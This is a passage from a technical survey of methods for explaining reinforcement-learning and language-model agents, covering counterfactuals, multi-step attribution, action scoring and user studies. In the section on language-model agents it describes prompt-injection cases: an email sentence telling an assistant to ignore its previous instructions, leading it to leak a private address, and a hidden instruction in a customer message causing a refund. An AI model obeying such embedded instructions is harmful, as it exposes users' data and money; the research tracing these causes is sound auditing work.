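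The comparison included a version of GANterfactual-RL for lists of features and three versions of RACCER. The original uses tree search. RACCER-Advance also looks at future actions, but uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best sequences found so far. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now. The researchers chose 100 states in which the best action was much better than the worst:

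| Method | Training time | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GANterfactual-RL | About 14 hours | Under a millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

All four methods found a counterfactual in 99% of cases, but the task was easy. Gajcin and colleagues set no foil and accepted any change of action, so a state in which the agent moves nine bikes instead of ten would count. A state was considered plausible if it respected the stations' capacities. The results don't include reachability, fidelity or uncertainty, the three measures that RACCER was designed to improve, and no users took part.

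Even RACCER's counterfactuals changed about 12 of the 38 features. This is hard to avoid when time passes between the original state and the counterfactual, because the weather, the demand and the other stations also change. A user who sees 12 differences can't tell which of them changed the agent's decision. Restoring features to their original values one at a time, as long as the agent still chooses the new action, would narrow them down, but the system might not be able to reach the resulting state.

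## Why do reasons for a single step fall short when decisions form a sequence?

Most methods for explaining an agent's actions treat each decision by itself, and there are good reasons to do so. In a Markov decision process, the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so an agent that observes the whole state doesn't need to remember how it got there. A Q-value also accounts for the future, because it adds up all the rewards the agent expects. Sometimes a single step is what needs explaining, as in Elashkin and Grumberg's example of a taxi that suddenly turns into a wall.

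The case against explaining one step at a time consists of several separate complaints. This defence answers some of them much better than others.

### A foil that lasts one step

Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 points at its destination and loses 1 point per step, with no discounting. The left route takes six steps, so it is worth 14 points. The right route takes ten steps and crosses a loading bay, where the robot has a 50% chance of colliding and losing 20 points. That route is worth 20 − 10 − 10 = 0 points on average. The robot turns left, and the bystander asks why it didn't go right.

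The usual answer is the difference between the two actions' Q-values. But the Q-value of turning right is calculated as if the robot returns to its own policy after one step, and that policy is to use the left route. The robot would therefore turn round, drive back to the junction and go left, arriving after eight steps with 12 points, 2 fewer than if it had turned left at first. If a program splits this gap by reward type, delivery and collisions cancel out, and the bystander learns only that turning right would take two steps longer. This is correct, but it leaves out the main problem with the route the bystander meant, which is worse by 14 points.

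A simulation such as COViz, by Amitai and colleagues, depends on the same assumption. Simulating more steps wouldn't reveal the hazard either, because a robot that turns back after one step never goes near the loading bay.

What matters is how long the foil stays in force. Suppose the loading bay is on the fifth step of the right route, and a program makes the robot keep right for some number of steps before its own policy takes over:

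| Forced steps to the right | What the robot does next | Value | Gap | Does the comparison include the hazard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Turns back | 12 | 2 | No |
| 2 | Turns back | 10 | 4 | No |
| 3 | Turns back | 8 | 6 | No |
| 4 | Turns back | 6 | 8 | No |
| 5 or more | Carries on to the destination | 0 | 14 | Yes |

In van der Waa and colleagues' foil policies, this depends on σ. They recommend simulating at least 3σ steps because the suggestion has almost no weight after that. In this example, a σ that is slightly too small would leave out the hazard.

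The gaps of 2 and 14 are consistent with each other. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states the identity that connects them, the performance difference lemma, and credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). If π is the robot's policy and μ is the user's route, then without discounting

V_π(s₀) − V_μ(s₀) = expected sum of [V_π(s) − Q_π(s, μ(s))] over the states s that μ visits

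where V_π(s) is the value of following the robot's policy from state s. Each term is a one-step gap. It measures what the robot would lose by taking the next step of the user's route and then returning to its own policy. On the right route, the first four terms are 2 points each. The fifth is 6, because turning back just before the loading bay is worth 10 points and crossing it is worth 4. The last five are zero, because once the robot has crossed, carrying on is the best thing to do. The terms add up to 14.

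The usual contrast therefore reports only the first term of a longer sum. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the same identity for training. By that identity, a new policy does at least as well as the old one if, in every state, its actions are on average at least as good as the old policy's, according to the old policy's estimates. The identity also means that a program could answer the bystander with the Q-values the agent already has. It would follow the user's route and report the gap at each step, though those Q-values may be inaccurate on a route the robot avoids.

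Another option is to calculate complete policies as foils. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) does this for problems with a known model. For each quality that matters, such as time, the program limits that quality and solves the decision problem again. This gives the best policy that improves on the original in that respect, if there is one. In the robot's case there is none, because the left route is both shorter and safer. "No other route is quicker or safer" would be a good answer for the bystander, though it would still leave out the loading bay.

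A Q-value includes the whole future, but the foil's Q-value assumes that the robot turns back at the first opportunity, so it does not answer the question here. A one-step foil is adequate only if the questioner means a single step. For example, when a taxi turns into a wall, the obvious alternative is any other move followed by normal driving, and the Q-values make that comparison.

### Causes that lie further back

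Suppose the robot interrupts a delivery to recharge. An attribution to the present state correctly identifies the low battery as the reason. But the battery is low because the robot took a long detour earlier, and anyone who wants to prevent such interruptions needs to know about the detour.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, present a way to trace an action back to earlier states and actions. They start from a causal graph that shows which features affect which others, both within a step and from one step to the next. They assume the graph is known, and learn an equation for each variable from recorded runs:

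Vᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ) + Uᵢ

The parents are the variables with arrows into Vᵢ, and Uᵢ stands for chance and anything unobserved. Because Uᵢ is simply added, the program can recover its value in the actual run by subtraction. It then changes one feature by a small amount δ, keeps every Uᵢ as it was, and recalculates everything the change affects, including the action. The feature's importance is

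w = |new action − actual action| / δ

To account for earlier time steps, Wang and colleagues chain copies of the model, one for each step. A change at the first step then passes through all the later ones to the present action. If the actions are discrete, a small change often doesn't alter the action, which gives an importance of zero, so they also have a version that measures the change in Q-value.

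They used the Q-value version to trace the fourth decision in a game of Blackjack. The importance of the player's total and of the dealer's card stayed about the same across the earlier steps, while the player's earlier decisions mattered more the closer they were to the fourth. The total's importance stayed constant because an extra point in the hand at the first step is usually still an extra point at the fourth, when the player acts on the total. The earlier total is therefore the same reason at an earlier time, rather than an additional one.

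If an agent observes the full state and has no other memory, past events can affect its choice only through the present state. An explanation of that choice can therefore cover everything the agent used without mentioning past events, but it can't explain how the agent reached that state.

These two questions can have conflicting answers. In another test, a car has to reach a stopping point as quickly as possible by accelerating fully and then braking fully. Its policy switches to braking based on the distance left, so a saliency method gives the distance travelled an importance of zero. Wang and colleagues' method gives both distances the same peak importance, 0.502, around the time the car starts to brake, because travelling farther reduces the distance left. They consider this an advantage, and it is for someone asking what in the environment led to the braking, but a programmer inspecting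 the policy wouldn't find any dependence on distance travelled. In a crop irrigation task, the method even assigns importance to rainfall, which isn't one of the policy's inputs.

The scores also have no sign and no foil, and they can depend on the size of δ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned equations would bias the scores. The tests used small simulations, and the researchers judged the results mainly by whether they made sense.

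The defence is much weaker for agents that don't observe the full state. The search robot that Kraske and colleagues simulated had to combine clues from its whole search, so its latest clue alone couldn't explain its next move. Agents built on language models work from a long record of instructions and observations, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* that many steps can separate an action from its cause.

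*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution can diagnose failures in such agents. A language model read the record of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which rules of good behaviour the agent had broken. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. LIME and SHAP could show which kinds of behaviour went with success across many runs, but they couldn't reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. This is weaker evidence against explaining single steps than it seems, because the study used them to relate success to broad kinds of behaviour, such as recovering from errors, rather than to relate an action to what the agent had observed before it.

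A single error may be what needs explaining, but someone has to find it first, and it may have happened several steps before the failure. Suppose the robot enters a steep ramp too fast and, three steps later, hits a trolley it can no longer avoid. At the last step every action leads to the same collision, so the Q-values are equal and contrasting any two actions shows no difference between them. The mistake was entering the ramp at that speed, but the robot's own Q-values won't reveal it there either. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, its choice will always look best by its own Q-values. Finding the mistake requires some other standard, such as the values estimated by a better agent.

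### Actions that are part of a plan

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that explanations of one state leave out the actions the agent will take next, which a supervisor needs to know before trusting it. Their test environment, PrereqWorld, resembles a small factory. The agent can hold one of each item, and making an item usually uses up the items that go into it. In one version, item 1 is the goal and requires items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Every action costs 1 point except the one that completes item 1. Starting with nothing, the agent's best plan is:

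1. Make item 4.
2. Use it to make item 3.
3. Make item 4 again.
4. Combine items 3 and 4 into item 1.

The first and third actions both make item 4 but for different purposes, and a contrast between Q-values can't show this difference. At the first step, making item 4 has a Q-value of −3 and every other action has −4, because the others have no effect and waste a turn. At the third step, the values are −1 and −2. In both cases, the explanation is that any other action would score 1 point lower. A feature attribution could at least show that the agent already has item 3 at the third step, but not that the first item 4 goes into item 3 and the second into the final product.

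Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the AAAI-26 conference, make the general argument. Feature attribution may reveal what influenced an action, but it doesn't show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. They point out that research on planning had dealt with this problem much earlier, by justifying each action through its role in the plan. One tool is the causal link, which connects an action to a later one that depends on its result. In the factory, the links would be:

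| Action | What it provides | Later action that needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make item 4 (first time) | Item 4 | Make item 3 |
| Make item 3 | Item 3 | Make item 1 |
| Make item 4 (second time) | Item 4 | Make item 1 |

The causal links distinguish the two identical actions. Baier and colleagues argue that methods from planning, robotics and reinforcement learning could in principle be used in all three fields, and that researchers too rarely try. Causal links would need some adapting for reinforcement learning, because a planner starts from a written description of what each action requires and changes, and it produces an explicit plan, while a learned policy may contain neither. The policy may only map each state to an action. If item 4 went missing, the agent would then make another without revising any plan. In that case, "It made item 4 in order to make item 3" would describe what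 the policy normally leads to, and further evidence would be needed to show that the agent represents this purpose internally.

An agent may also abandon its plan partway through when something happens that its model didn't cover. The purpose that explained the first step may then no longer explain the third. Baier and colleagues list this among the open questions.

The defence is partly right about plans. Making item 4 is useful only because of the later steps, so its purpose does contribute to the Q-value, but a single number doesn't show that purpose. Some explanations of single actions do show it. The method in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* predicts which later action the current one makes possible, and a belief map would show that the agent expects to reach the state in which it has item 3. The objection applies to feature attributions and Q-values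 alone, but not to every explanation of a single action. Topin and Veloso's own solution explains each action by its place in a graph of the agent's expected moves between groups of similar states.

### Why separate explanations don't add up

Adding up the differences in Q-values at each step explains a whole route only if the steps are those of the foil's route, as in the performance difference lemma. On the robot's own route, moving one step the wrong way would lose the robot 2 points at each of the six steps to the left, or 12 in all. That total is the loss from going the wrong way once at every step, which isn't an alternative anyone would ask about.

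Sets of features that explain single steps don't combine neatly into an explanation of the whole sequence either. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends minimal sufficient sets from one decision to a run of k steps. An explanation is a list of k feature sets, one for each step. It is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees all k actions, whatever values the other features take, as long as each state could follow from the one before.

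If a program finds a sufficient set for each step separately and joins them, the result is sufficient, because each set guarantees its own action. But the joined set may not be minimal, even if each separate set is as small as possible. Bassan and colleagues prove this with a two-step example where an agent has three inputs and the third never changes. The third input alone guarantees the action at both steps, so the joined explanation lists it twice. The second mention is unnecessary because fixing the input at the first step also fixes it at the second. Similarly, the delivery robot's explanation might cite the parcel's address at every step, even though citing it once would be enough.

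The Markov property does not prevent this problem, because the transitions from one state to the next make the repeated features redundant. However, the problem only affects people who ask about a run, since a minimal explanation of one turn is still minimal for someone who asks only about that turn.

To find shorter explanations of a run, a program has to account for the allowed transitions. The direct way is to join copies of the agent's network, one for each step, into one large network, but the time needed to verify a network can grow exponentially with its size. Bassan and colleagues developed two faster methods.

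The incremental method tries to free features one at a time, as for a single decision, but takes the steps in order. While it works on step i, every feature in the later steps is still fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that if freeing a feature at step i changes any action, it changes the action at step i. The program therefore has to check only that action, which takes one copy of the network.

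This produces a minimal explanation, though not always the smallest. The backward method finds the smallest by searching for contrastive examples, which are sets of features that could change at least one action if altered. Every sufficient explanation must fix at least one feature from each contrastive example, and the smallest set of features that does so is the smallest explanation.

The search starts with a change that would alter the action at one step and works backwards to check whether that change could have happened. The change may be possible by itself, or only if some features at earlier steps change too. If the transitions rule out both, the program discards the change.

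Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent with eight inputs crosses a grid with obstacles in up to 14 steps. TurtleBot is a wheeled robot with nine inputs, and its runs had up to eight steps. The averages cover only the runs that a method solved within the time limit of three hours per step:

| Method | GridWorld: features | GridWorld: seconds | GridWorld: solved | TurtleBot: features | TurtleBot: seconds | TurtleBot: solved |
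| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal sets for separate steps, joined | 34 | 1 | 99.9% | 24 | 1 | 100% |
| Smallest sets for separate steps, joined | 35 | 4 | 98.3% | 17 | 77 | 100% |
| One large network, minimal | 33 | 304 | 98% | 6 | 1,084 | 91.2% |
| Incremental, minimal | 18 | 1 | 99.7% | 6 | 764 | 97.1% |
| Backward, smallest | 7 | 39 | 99.7% | 5 | 267 | 96.8% |

The second and last rows are the best to compare, because both methods look for the smallest sets and only the backward method uses the transitions. Ignoring the transitions made the explanations five times as long in GridWorld and more than three times as long for TurtleBot. The large-network and incremental methods both guarantee minimal explanations, yet in GridWorld one averaged 33 features and the other 18.

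TurtleBot's movements explain why the transitions help so much. In nearly all the steps tested, the robot turned 30° on the spot. After such a turn, each distance reading moves to the neighbouring sensor, the distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to the target changes by a known amount, so eight of the nine inputs can be calculated from the inputs before the turn.

In one GridWorld run of eight steps, fixing five of the 64 inputs was enough to guarantee the whole path. These inputs were part of the agent's location at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth. The explanation is short, but it includes no foil, reward or purpose, so it wouldn't help the bystander understand why the agent took this path rather than another. The method also needs the transitions written out as constraints, and the networks were tiny, with GridWorld's having two layers of eight neurons.

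Bassan and colleagues also compared their explanations with those of LIME and SHAP. They had each tool select as many features as the smallest explanation contained, then checked whether those features were sufficient. For single steps, LIME's features were sufficient in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, while SHAP's were sufficient in 2% and 23%. The figures were between 0 and 2% for two steps and at most 2.1% for longer runs.

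Bassan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that such tools become less reliable over several steps. But if the steps were independent, a tool that is right about one step in five would be right about two in a row only 4% of the time, so multiplication alone may explain much of the drop. The test is also severe, because LIME and SHAP rank features by influence and don't search for sufficient sets, and a limit equal to the smallest possible size leaves no room for a wrong choice.

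## How can an action be explained by its place in a longer run of behaviour?

When the delivery robot arrives late, its supervisor may want to know which moves caused the delay. Bassan and colleagues' sufficient sets can guarantee a whole path, but they don't show which actions mattered to the result. Other methods look for these actions by calculating how likely the result would have been after a different action, or by rerunning the agent with its actions changed.

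### Scoring past actions

Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, score every action in a recorded run, which they call a history. The user states a condition, such as "the agent has reached the goal" or "the agent has fallen into a hole". For each action a that was available in a state, a program calculates u(a), the probability that the condition will hold k steps later if the agent takes a and then follows its policy. The score of the action the agent took is

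score(a) = u(a) − average of u(a′) over the other available actions a′

and it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the condition is that the robot has delivered its parcel, and that the probabilities are 0.9 for turning left, 0.7 for waiting and 0.5 for turning right. Turning left then scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

One test uses Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The agent moves in the direction it chooses 60% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In a run of five moves, with falling into a hole as the condition, one move scored 0.315 and the other four scored below zero. The high-scoring move had given the agent at least a 60% chance of falling into a nearby hole, but the agent slipped sideways and missed it. The score therefore measures how much a choice raised the probability of the condition, not whether it led to what happened. This is useful for finding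 risky decisions, but someone investigating a particular accident could blame a move that did no harm.

Negative scores are useful too. In a task where drones spread out to cover an area, one drone's first move scored −0.339 because it took the drone towards another. Its next move scored 0.475 because no other action would have started to separate the two.

The choice of k needs some care. By default, k equals the length of the run for every action, so the program scores the last action by what is likely several steps after the run ended. This hardly matters for a hole, because the agent can't leave it. But a drone can lose and regain a clear view, so the score may describe a different moment from the one the user asked about.

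Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to follow every possible sequence of outcomes. If each action has b possible outcomes, k steps can produce bᵏ sequences. Five steps can produce up to 243 sequences on the ice, where each action has up to three possible outcomes, and up to 16,807 in Connect Four, where the opponent has up to seven replies. Saulières and colleagues prove that the calculation is at least as hard as counting the groups of k mutually connected points in a network, and known methods for that problem slow down sharply as k grows.

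The shortcut follows every outcome for the first few steps and only the most likely one after that. In Connect Four, this cut the average time for a five-move run from 21.5 seconds to as little as 0.33 seconds. The shortcut and the full calculation gave the same most important action in 76% of Connect Four runs and in 87% to 89% of runs in the other tasks.

Saulières and colleagues also report that the two sets of scores have an average similarity of at least 0.918, on a scale from the worst conceivable mismatch up to 1, which means identical. High similarity is easy to reach on this scale because most scores are near zero. In their example of a lost game of Connect Four, a program that gave every move a score of zero would reach 0.919.

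### Working backwards from the result

In *Backward explanation via redefinition of predicates*, Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024) avoid looking far ahead by starting at the end of the run:

1. Score only the last few actions, and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Take the state in which the agent chose that action, and find a small set of its features that usually gives at least as good a chance of meeting the condition, whatever the other features are.
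3. Make those features the new condition, and repeat with the few actions that came before.

In one example, a man called Bob works, shops, watches television, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads. At the end he isn't hungry. Of his last four actions, eating matters most for that outcome. Before the meal he was hungry and had a full fridge, so this state becomes the next condition to explain. Of the four actions before the meal, shopping matters most for reaching that state. The resulting explanation, that Bob isn't hungry because he went shopping and then ate, resembles the causal links that planning programs use.

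In Frozen Lake, looking 12 steps ahead can mean following 3¹², or about 531,000, sequences for each action, compared with 81 for four steps. On a laptop, runs of 12 actions took 2 seconds to explain in Frozen Lake, 10 in Connect Four and 13 in the drone task.

However, the conditions can quickly become too narrow. In the Connect Four example, the most important move for winning scored 0.726, while the most important moves for the next three conditions scored 0.113, 0.003 and 0.003. Only a single arrangement of the board could meet one of these conditions, so hardly any choice made that arrangement more likely. The chain of conditions also gets weaker as it grows longer, because each condition is only a possible cause of the one after it.

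A different chain might be just as good. To save time, the program finds only one set of features at each stage. It tries dropping features one at a time, judging each from ten sampled states. The result therefore depends on the order in which it tries the features, as it does for other minimal sets. Both versions of the method also need known transition probabilities and a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state.

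### Replacing decisions with a default

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) compare an agent's choices with a single default action, such as repeating the previous action. They suspect that most of a trained agent's decisions achieve little more than the default would.

Their method comes from software testing, where tools look for a bug by finding the lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. Pouget and colleagues run the agent many times. In each run, the agent takes the default action in a random selection of the states it visits. The user defines success, for example as a reward above some threshold. A state ranks high if runs tend to succeed when the agent follows its own policy there and fail when it takes the default. (Taken literally, the printed definitions would reverse this ranking.)

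They combine four scoring formulas. With success and failure the right way round, one of them is

score = p / (p + f)

where p is the share of successful runs through a state in which the agent kept its own action there, and f is the same share of failed runs. If the robot kept its own action at a junction in 90% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, the junction scores 0.75. A stretch of corridor where both shares are 60% scores 0.5.

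To test the ranking, they let the agent follow its own policy only in the highest-ranked states and take the default everywhere else. The table shows how much of the policy they had to keep to recover 90% of the original reward:

| Environment | States where the agent keeps its own action | Steps where it keeps its own action | The same share of steps with a random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
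| Cart Pole | 31% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 99% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 98% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 92% | 91% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 98% | 99% |

In Cart Pole, the agent needed the trained policy in only about a fifth of the steps, which supports their suspicion. The Atari results mostly don't support it. In six of the 23 games, the agent never got back to 90% of the reward, and in 13 of the other 17, it still had to follow its own policy in at least 84% of steps. The results look much better when measured by the share of states, but that measure counts every state that came up in the altered runs, including ones the agent seldom visits. Pouget and colleagues attribute the poor results to the huge number of possible screens, many of which never came up while they were computing the ranking.

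The default also affects which decisions look important. In MiniGrid, where the agent walks through a gap in a wall to reach a goal, the states where it turns ranked as more important than those where it walks straight ahead. This ranking is almost inevitable when the default is to repeat the previous action, because an agent walking straight ahead is already following the default.

### Replacing one action everywhere

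Instead of altering many different decisions, Gross changes one kind of decision throughout the policy. In the platelet study, the agent orders 14 units of stock in 11.8% of the 5,209 states it can reach. Gross changed all of these orders to 6 units, left the rest of the policy alone, and used COOL-MC to recalculate the probabilities:

| Event within 200 steps | Original policy | Orders of 14 changed to 6 |
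| --- | --- | --- |
| Running out of platelets | 2.9% | 2.87% |
| Filling the store completely | 1.05% | 1.03% |

This change applies throughout the run, unlike a one-step foil. The exact probabilities also include rare events that a simulation could miss.

Gross concludes that the agent places orders of 14 when it already has enough stock to manage with less. That is plausible, but the result has other possible explanations. The agent may rarely reach these states, which make up 11.8% of the states but not necessarily the same share of days. It may also make up for a small order by placing a larger one the next day.

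Also, the agent learned to minimise a penalty that depends on how many units are missing or expire, not either probability. Gross doesn't report how the smaller orders changed this penalty, so the study shows only that orders of 14 do little to prevent these two events, not why the agent prefers them. Gross also reports only this one replacement, so we can't tell whether orders of 14 are unusual in this respect.

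### Ranking whole runs

A supervisor with thousands of recorded runs may not know which of them to examine. *Know your Trajectory* presents a way to rank them. It starts with a common measure of how much a decision matters, which is the gap between the best and worst Q-values in a state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

It multiplies this gap by |V(s) / V(s_final)|, a term for closeness to the goal, where V is the value of a state and s_final is the goal state. The run's score is the average of this product over all its steps.

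The test used runs from throughout training, both good and bad. In Lunar Lander, the five runs with the highest scores had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The top five by Q-value gap alone had an average reward of 117, and all lasted until the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the two groups were nearly the same, at 68.8 and 70 steps.

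The method chooses the run with the best outcome in the top group and compares it with forced alternatives. In both tasks, all the alternatives were worse. When the researchers ranked the runs by Q-value gap alone, some alternatives were better than the chosen run.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each run's reward and length are already in the record, so anyone could find the best runs by sorting by reward. If the method starts from one of the best runs, most changes unsurprisingly make it worse. The supervisor would need to examine a bad run to explain a late delivery.

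The term for closeness to the goal is also doubtful. The agent loses a point for every step in Acrobot, so a state's value is well below zero at the start and rises towards zero near the goal. The ratio as printed would therefore be largest far from the goal.

According to *Know your Trajectory*, the method gives less insight into a fully trained agent, whose runs are all about equally good. The paper suggests looking for a few critical states within one run instead. Q-value gaps may not be the best way to find them. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that in Pac-Man the gap picks out states beside the food or close to a ghost that Pac-Man is hunting. The reward is already close in these states, so the gap misses the intermediate goals that got the agent there.

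Amitai and colleagues had a different problem when they used the gap to choose states for COViz. In these states, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path after one forced action that the two futures looked almost identical.

### Explaining a tendency

Sometimes a problem appears only across many runs. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so an explanation needs to address how often the service plays it rather than any single choice.

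Their approach, BXRL (behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning), sets out to explain the tendency itself. The user defines a behaviour measure m, which is any function that turns a policy into a single number. A higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, the measure is the average probability that the agent does anything other than slow down, taken over a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another. A computer can calculate such a measure from the policy alone, without running the agent.

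A measure can also contain a contrast:

| Question | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Why turn left rather than right at this junction? | π(left \| this junction) − π(right \| this junction) |
| Why turn left today when it turned right yesterday? | π(left \| today) − π(left \| yesterday) |

Averaging the first measure over many crowded junctions turns a question about one decision into a question about a habit.

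The measure makes the question precise but doesn't answer it. Rachum and colleagues propose adapting three existing methods to answer it, though they haven't implemented any of them. The first finds the training experiences that increased m, the second uses Shapley values to divide m among the features, and the third looks for the smallest change to the policy that would bring m to a chosen level. The Shapley version should be simple when m is an average of action probabilities. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging SVERL's behaviour values over the same observations would give each feature's contribution to m.

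They trained an agent to drive on a simulated motorway as an example for future methods to explain. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. They measured its tendency to crash with six hand-picked observations where the agent's action had led to a collision within two steps.

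Choosing the observations is the main difficulty. A measure of overtaking might use the probability of moving left when another car is 20 metres ahead, but it would give a low score to an agent that usually pulls out at 10 metres. Overtaking also takes several actions in order, so a good measure would have to combine them.

### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, such as a command to a tool. Its choice of action depends on the record so far, which contains its instructions, the user's messages, stored memories, tool results and its own earlier reasoning. One way to explain an action is therefore to find the parts of this record that led to it.

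In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this by giving the record back to the model one item at a time. After each item, they measure how likely the model is to produce the action it actually took:

gain of item i = log p(action | items 1 to i) − log p(action | items 1 to i − 1)

Each sentence in the items with the largest gains then gets a score that combines how much the action's log-probability falls without the sentence and how well the sentence supports the action by itself.

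In one example, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The item with the largest gain was a message in which the user said an expensive laptop had saved and earned them money. In another, an assistant leaks a private address after reading an email. The method traced the leak to a sentence in the email that told the assistant to ignore its previous instructions.

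The researchers tested the method on eight runs by the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have led to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for a method that only removes sentences one at a time. These figures match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may come from two cases. Agreement with people's guesses is also better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful.

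The gains depend on the order of the items, just as each feature's credit depends on the order when features are added one at a time. If two emails contained the same malicious instruction, the earlier one could get nearly all the credit.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the causes of bad outcomes by rerunning the agent with one step changed. The program can have the model make a decision again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the record or switch to another model. It then reruns the rest of the run many times and compares how often the outcome is bad, since a language model may act differently each time.

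Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. A support agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the earlier decision. To find that decision, the program returns to each step in turn and has the model choose again from the same position. But choosing again at an early step also changes everything after it, so even looking up the order seems to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which is the last point at which a new decision could have prevented the refund.

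The step that gets the blame under this rule depends on how many times the program reruns the agent. If the agent would back out at the last step 1% of the time, enough reruns would reveal this and shift the blame to that step.

The rule also identifies only one step, even if the failure needed two mistakes. For such cases, Shah calculates Shapley values, which divide the credit among the steps. In one test with a known answer, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, so each step should get half of the 0.91 credit, or 0.455. The program gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 to a third step that had no effect.

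These results show that the calculation works on artificial runs, but Shah didn't validate it on real failures. The method also can't handle tools with real side effects, such as one that sends the refund.

Different questions about the same action can have different answers. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. An auditor needs to see a rule about the number of passengers to learn which policy governed the cancellation, but needs to see the customer's request to learn where the reservation number came from.

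Their method uses the auditor's question to construct an alternative action that lacks the part in question, such as proceeding without committing to that reservation number. It then does the following:

1. A small language model receives the record and a choice between the real action and the alternative.
2. The method measures how sensitive the model's preference is to each word in the record, and gives more weight to words related to the question.
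3. It combines the results for each message and ranks the messages.

Three small models each rank the messages. If they agree on the top message, the method returns it as the source. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their top candidates.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 auditing questions and kept 1,041 of them for the final test. On those, the method found the right source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the best frontier model. It took about 30% less time than the fastest frontier model. The individual small models put the right source first only 38% to 57% of the time.

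The method uses small models in place of the one that acted, so it works even if the auditor can't inspect the original. But the ranking then shows what the small models respond to. Liu and colleagues say they trace an action's basis in the visible record, not in the acting model's internal computation. A message could be the correct source of a policy even if the agent never took it into account. An auditor can therefore use the method to check whether an action was authorised, but not to find out why the agent took it.

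### Which methods answer "why this rather than that?"

These methods differ in what they compare the action with, and only some of them let the questioner choose the foil:

| Method | What it compares the action with | Does it answer a contrastive question? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History explanations | The average of the other actions | Not for a particular foil |
| Ranked decisions | A default action | Only if the default is the foil |
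| Action replacement | Another action, wherever the agent chose the original | Yes, in terms of the outcomes it calculates |
| *Know your Trajectory* | Nothing in the ranking, then a forced action at each step | The forced actions show which outcome is better, but the ranking doesn't |
| BXRL | Another action or another observation | It states the question and leaves the answer to other methods |
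| Qian and colleagues | Anything else the model might have written | No, it ranks influences |
| Shah | A redrawn or forced step | Only a forced step has a particular foil |
| Liu and colleagues | An alternative based on the auditor's question | No, it uses the contrast to rank messages |

History explanations need only a small change to answer a contrastive question. In the robot example, turning left scored 0.3 against the average of the other actions. Subtracting the probability for turning right alone compares left with right and gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This would also stop other actions from affecting the score. With the average, if the robot could also reverse into a wall, with no chance of delivering the parcel, the score for turning left would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, even though the probabilities for left and right hadn't changed.

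A similar change would work for Qian and colleagues' method. To explain why a support agent issued a refund rather than sending a delivery update, a program could calculate each item's gain for both actions and subtract the gain for the update from the gain for the refund. A positive result would be a reason for the refund, and a negative one a reason for the update.

Liu and colleagues' method already compares two actions, but it discards the signs when it measures how sensitive the preference is to each word. A message that counted against cancelling the reservation could therefore rank as high as one that counted in favour of it.

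## Do these explanations help people understand and predict agents?

An explanation can include a foil and give the sign and size of every reason without helping people understand the agent. To test whether explanations help, researchers show them to people and then either ask for opinions or set a task with a right answer. The opinions include how satisfying an explanation is and how much people trust the agent. The tasks include predicting the agent's next action, working out which rewards it values most, and picking the better of two agents. The same explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

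### Asking people what they prefer

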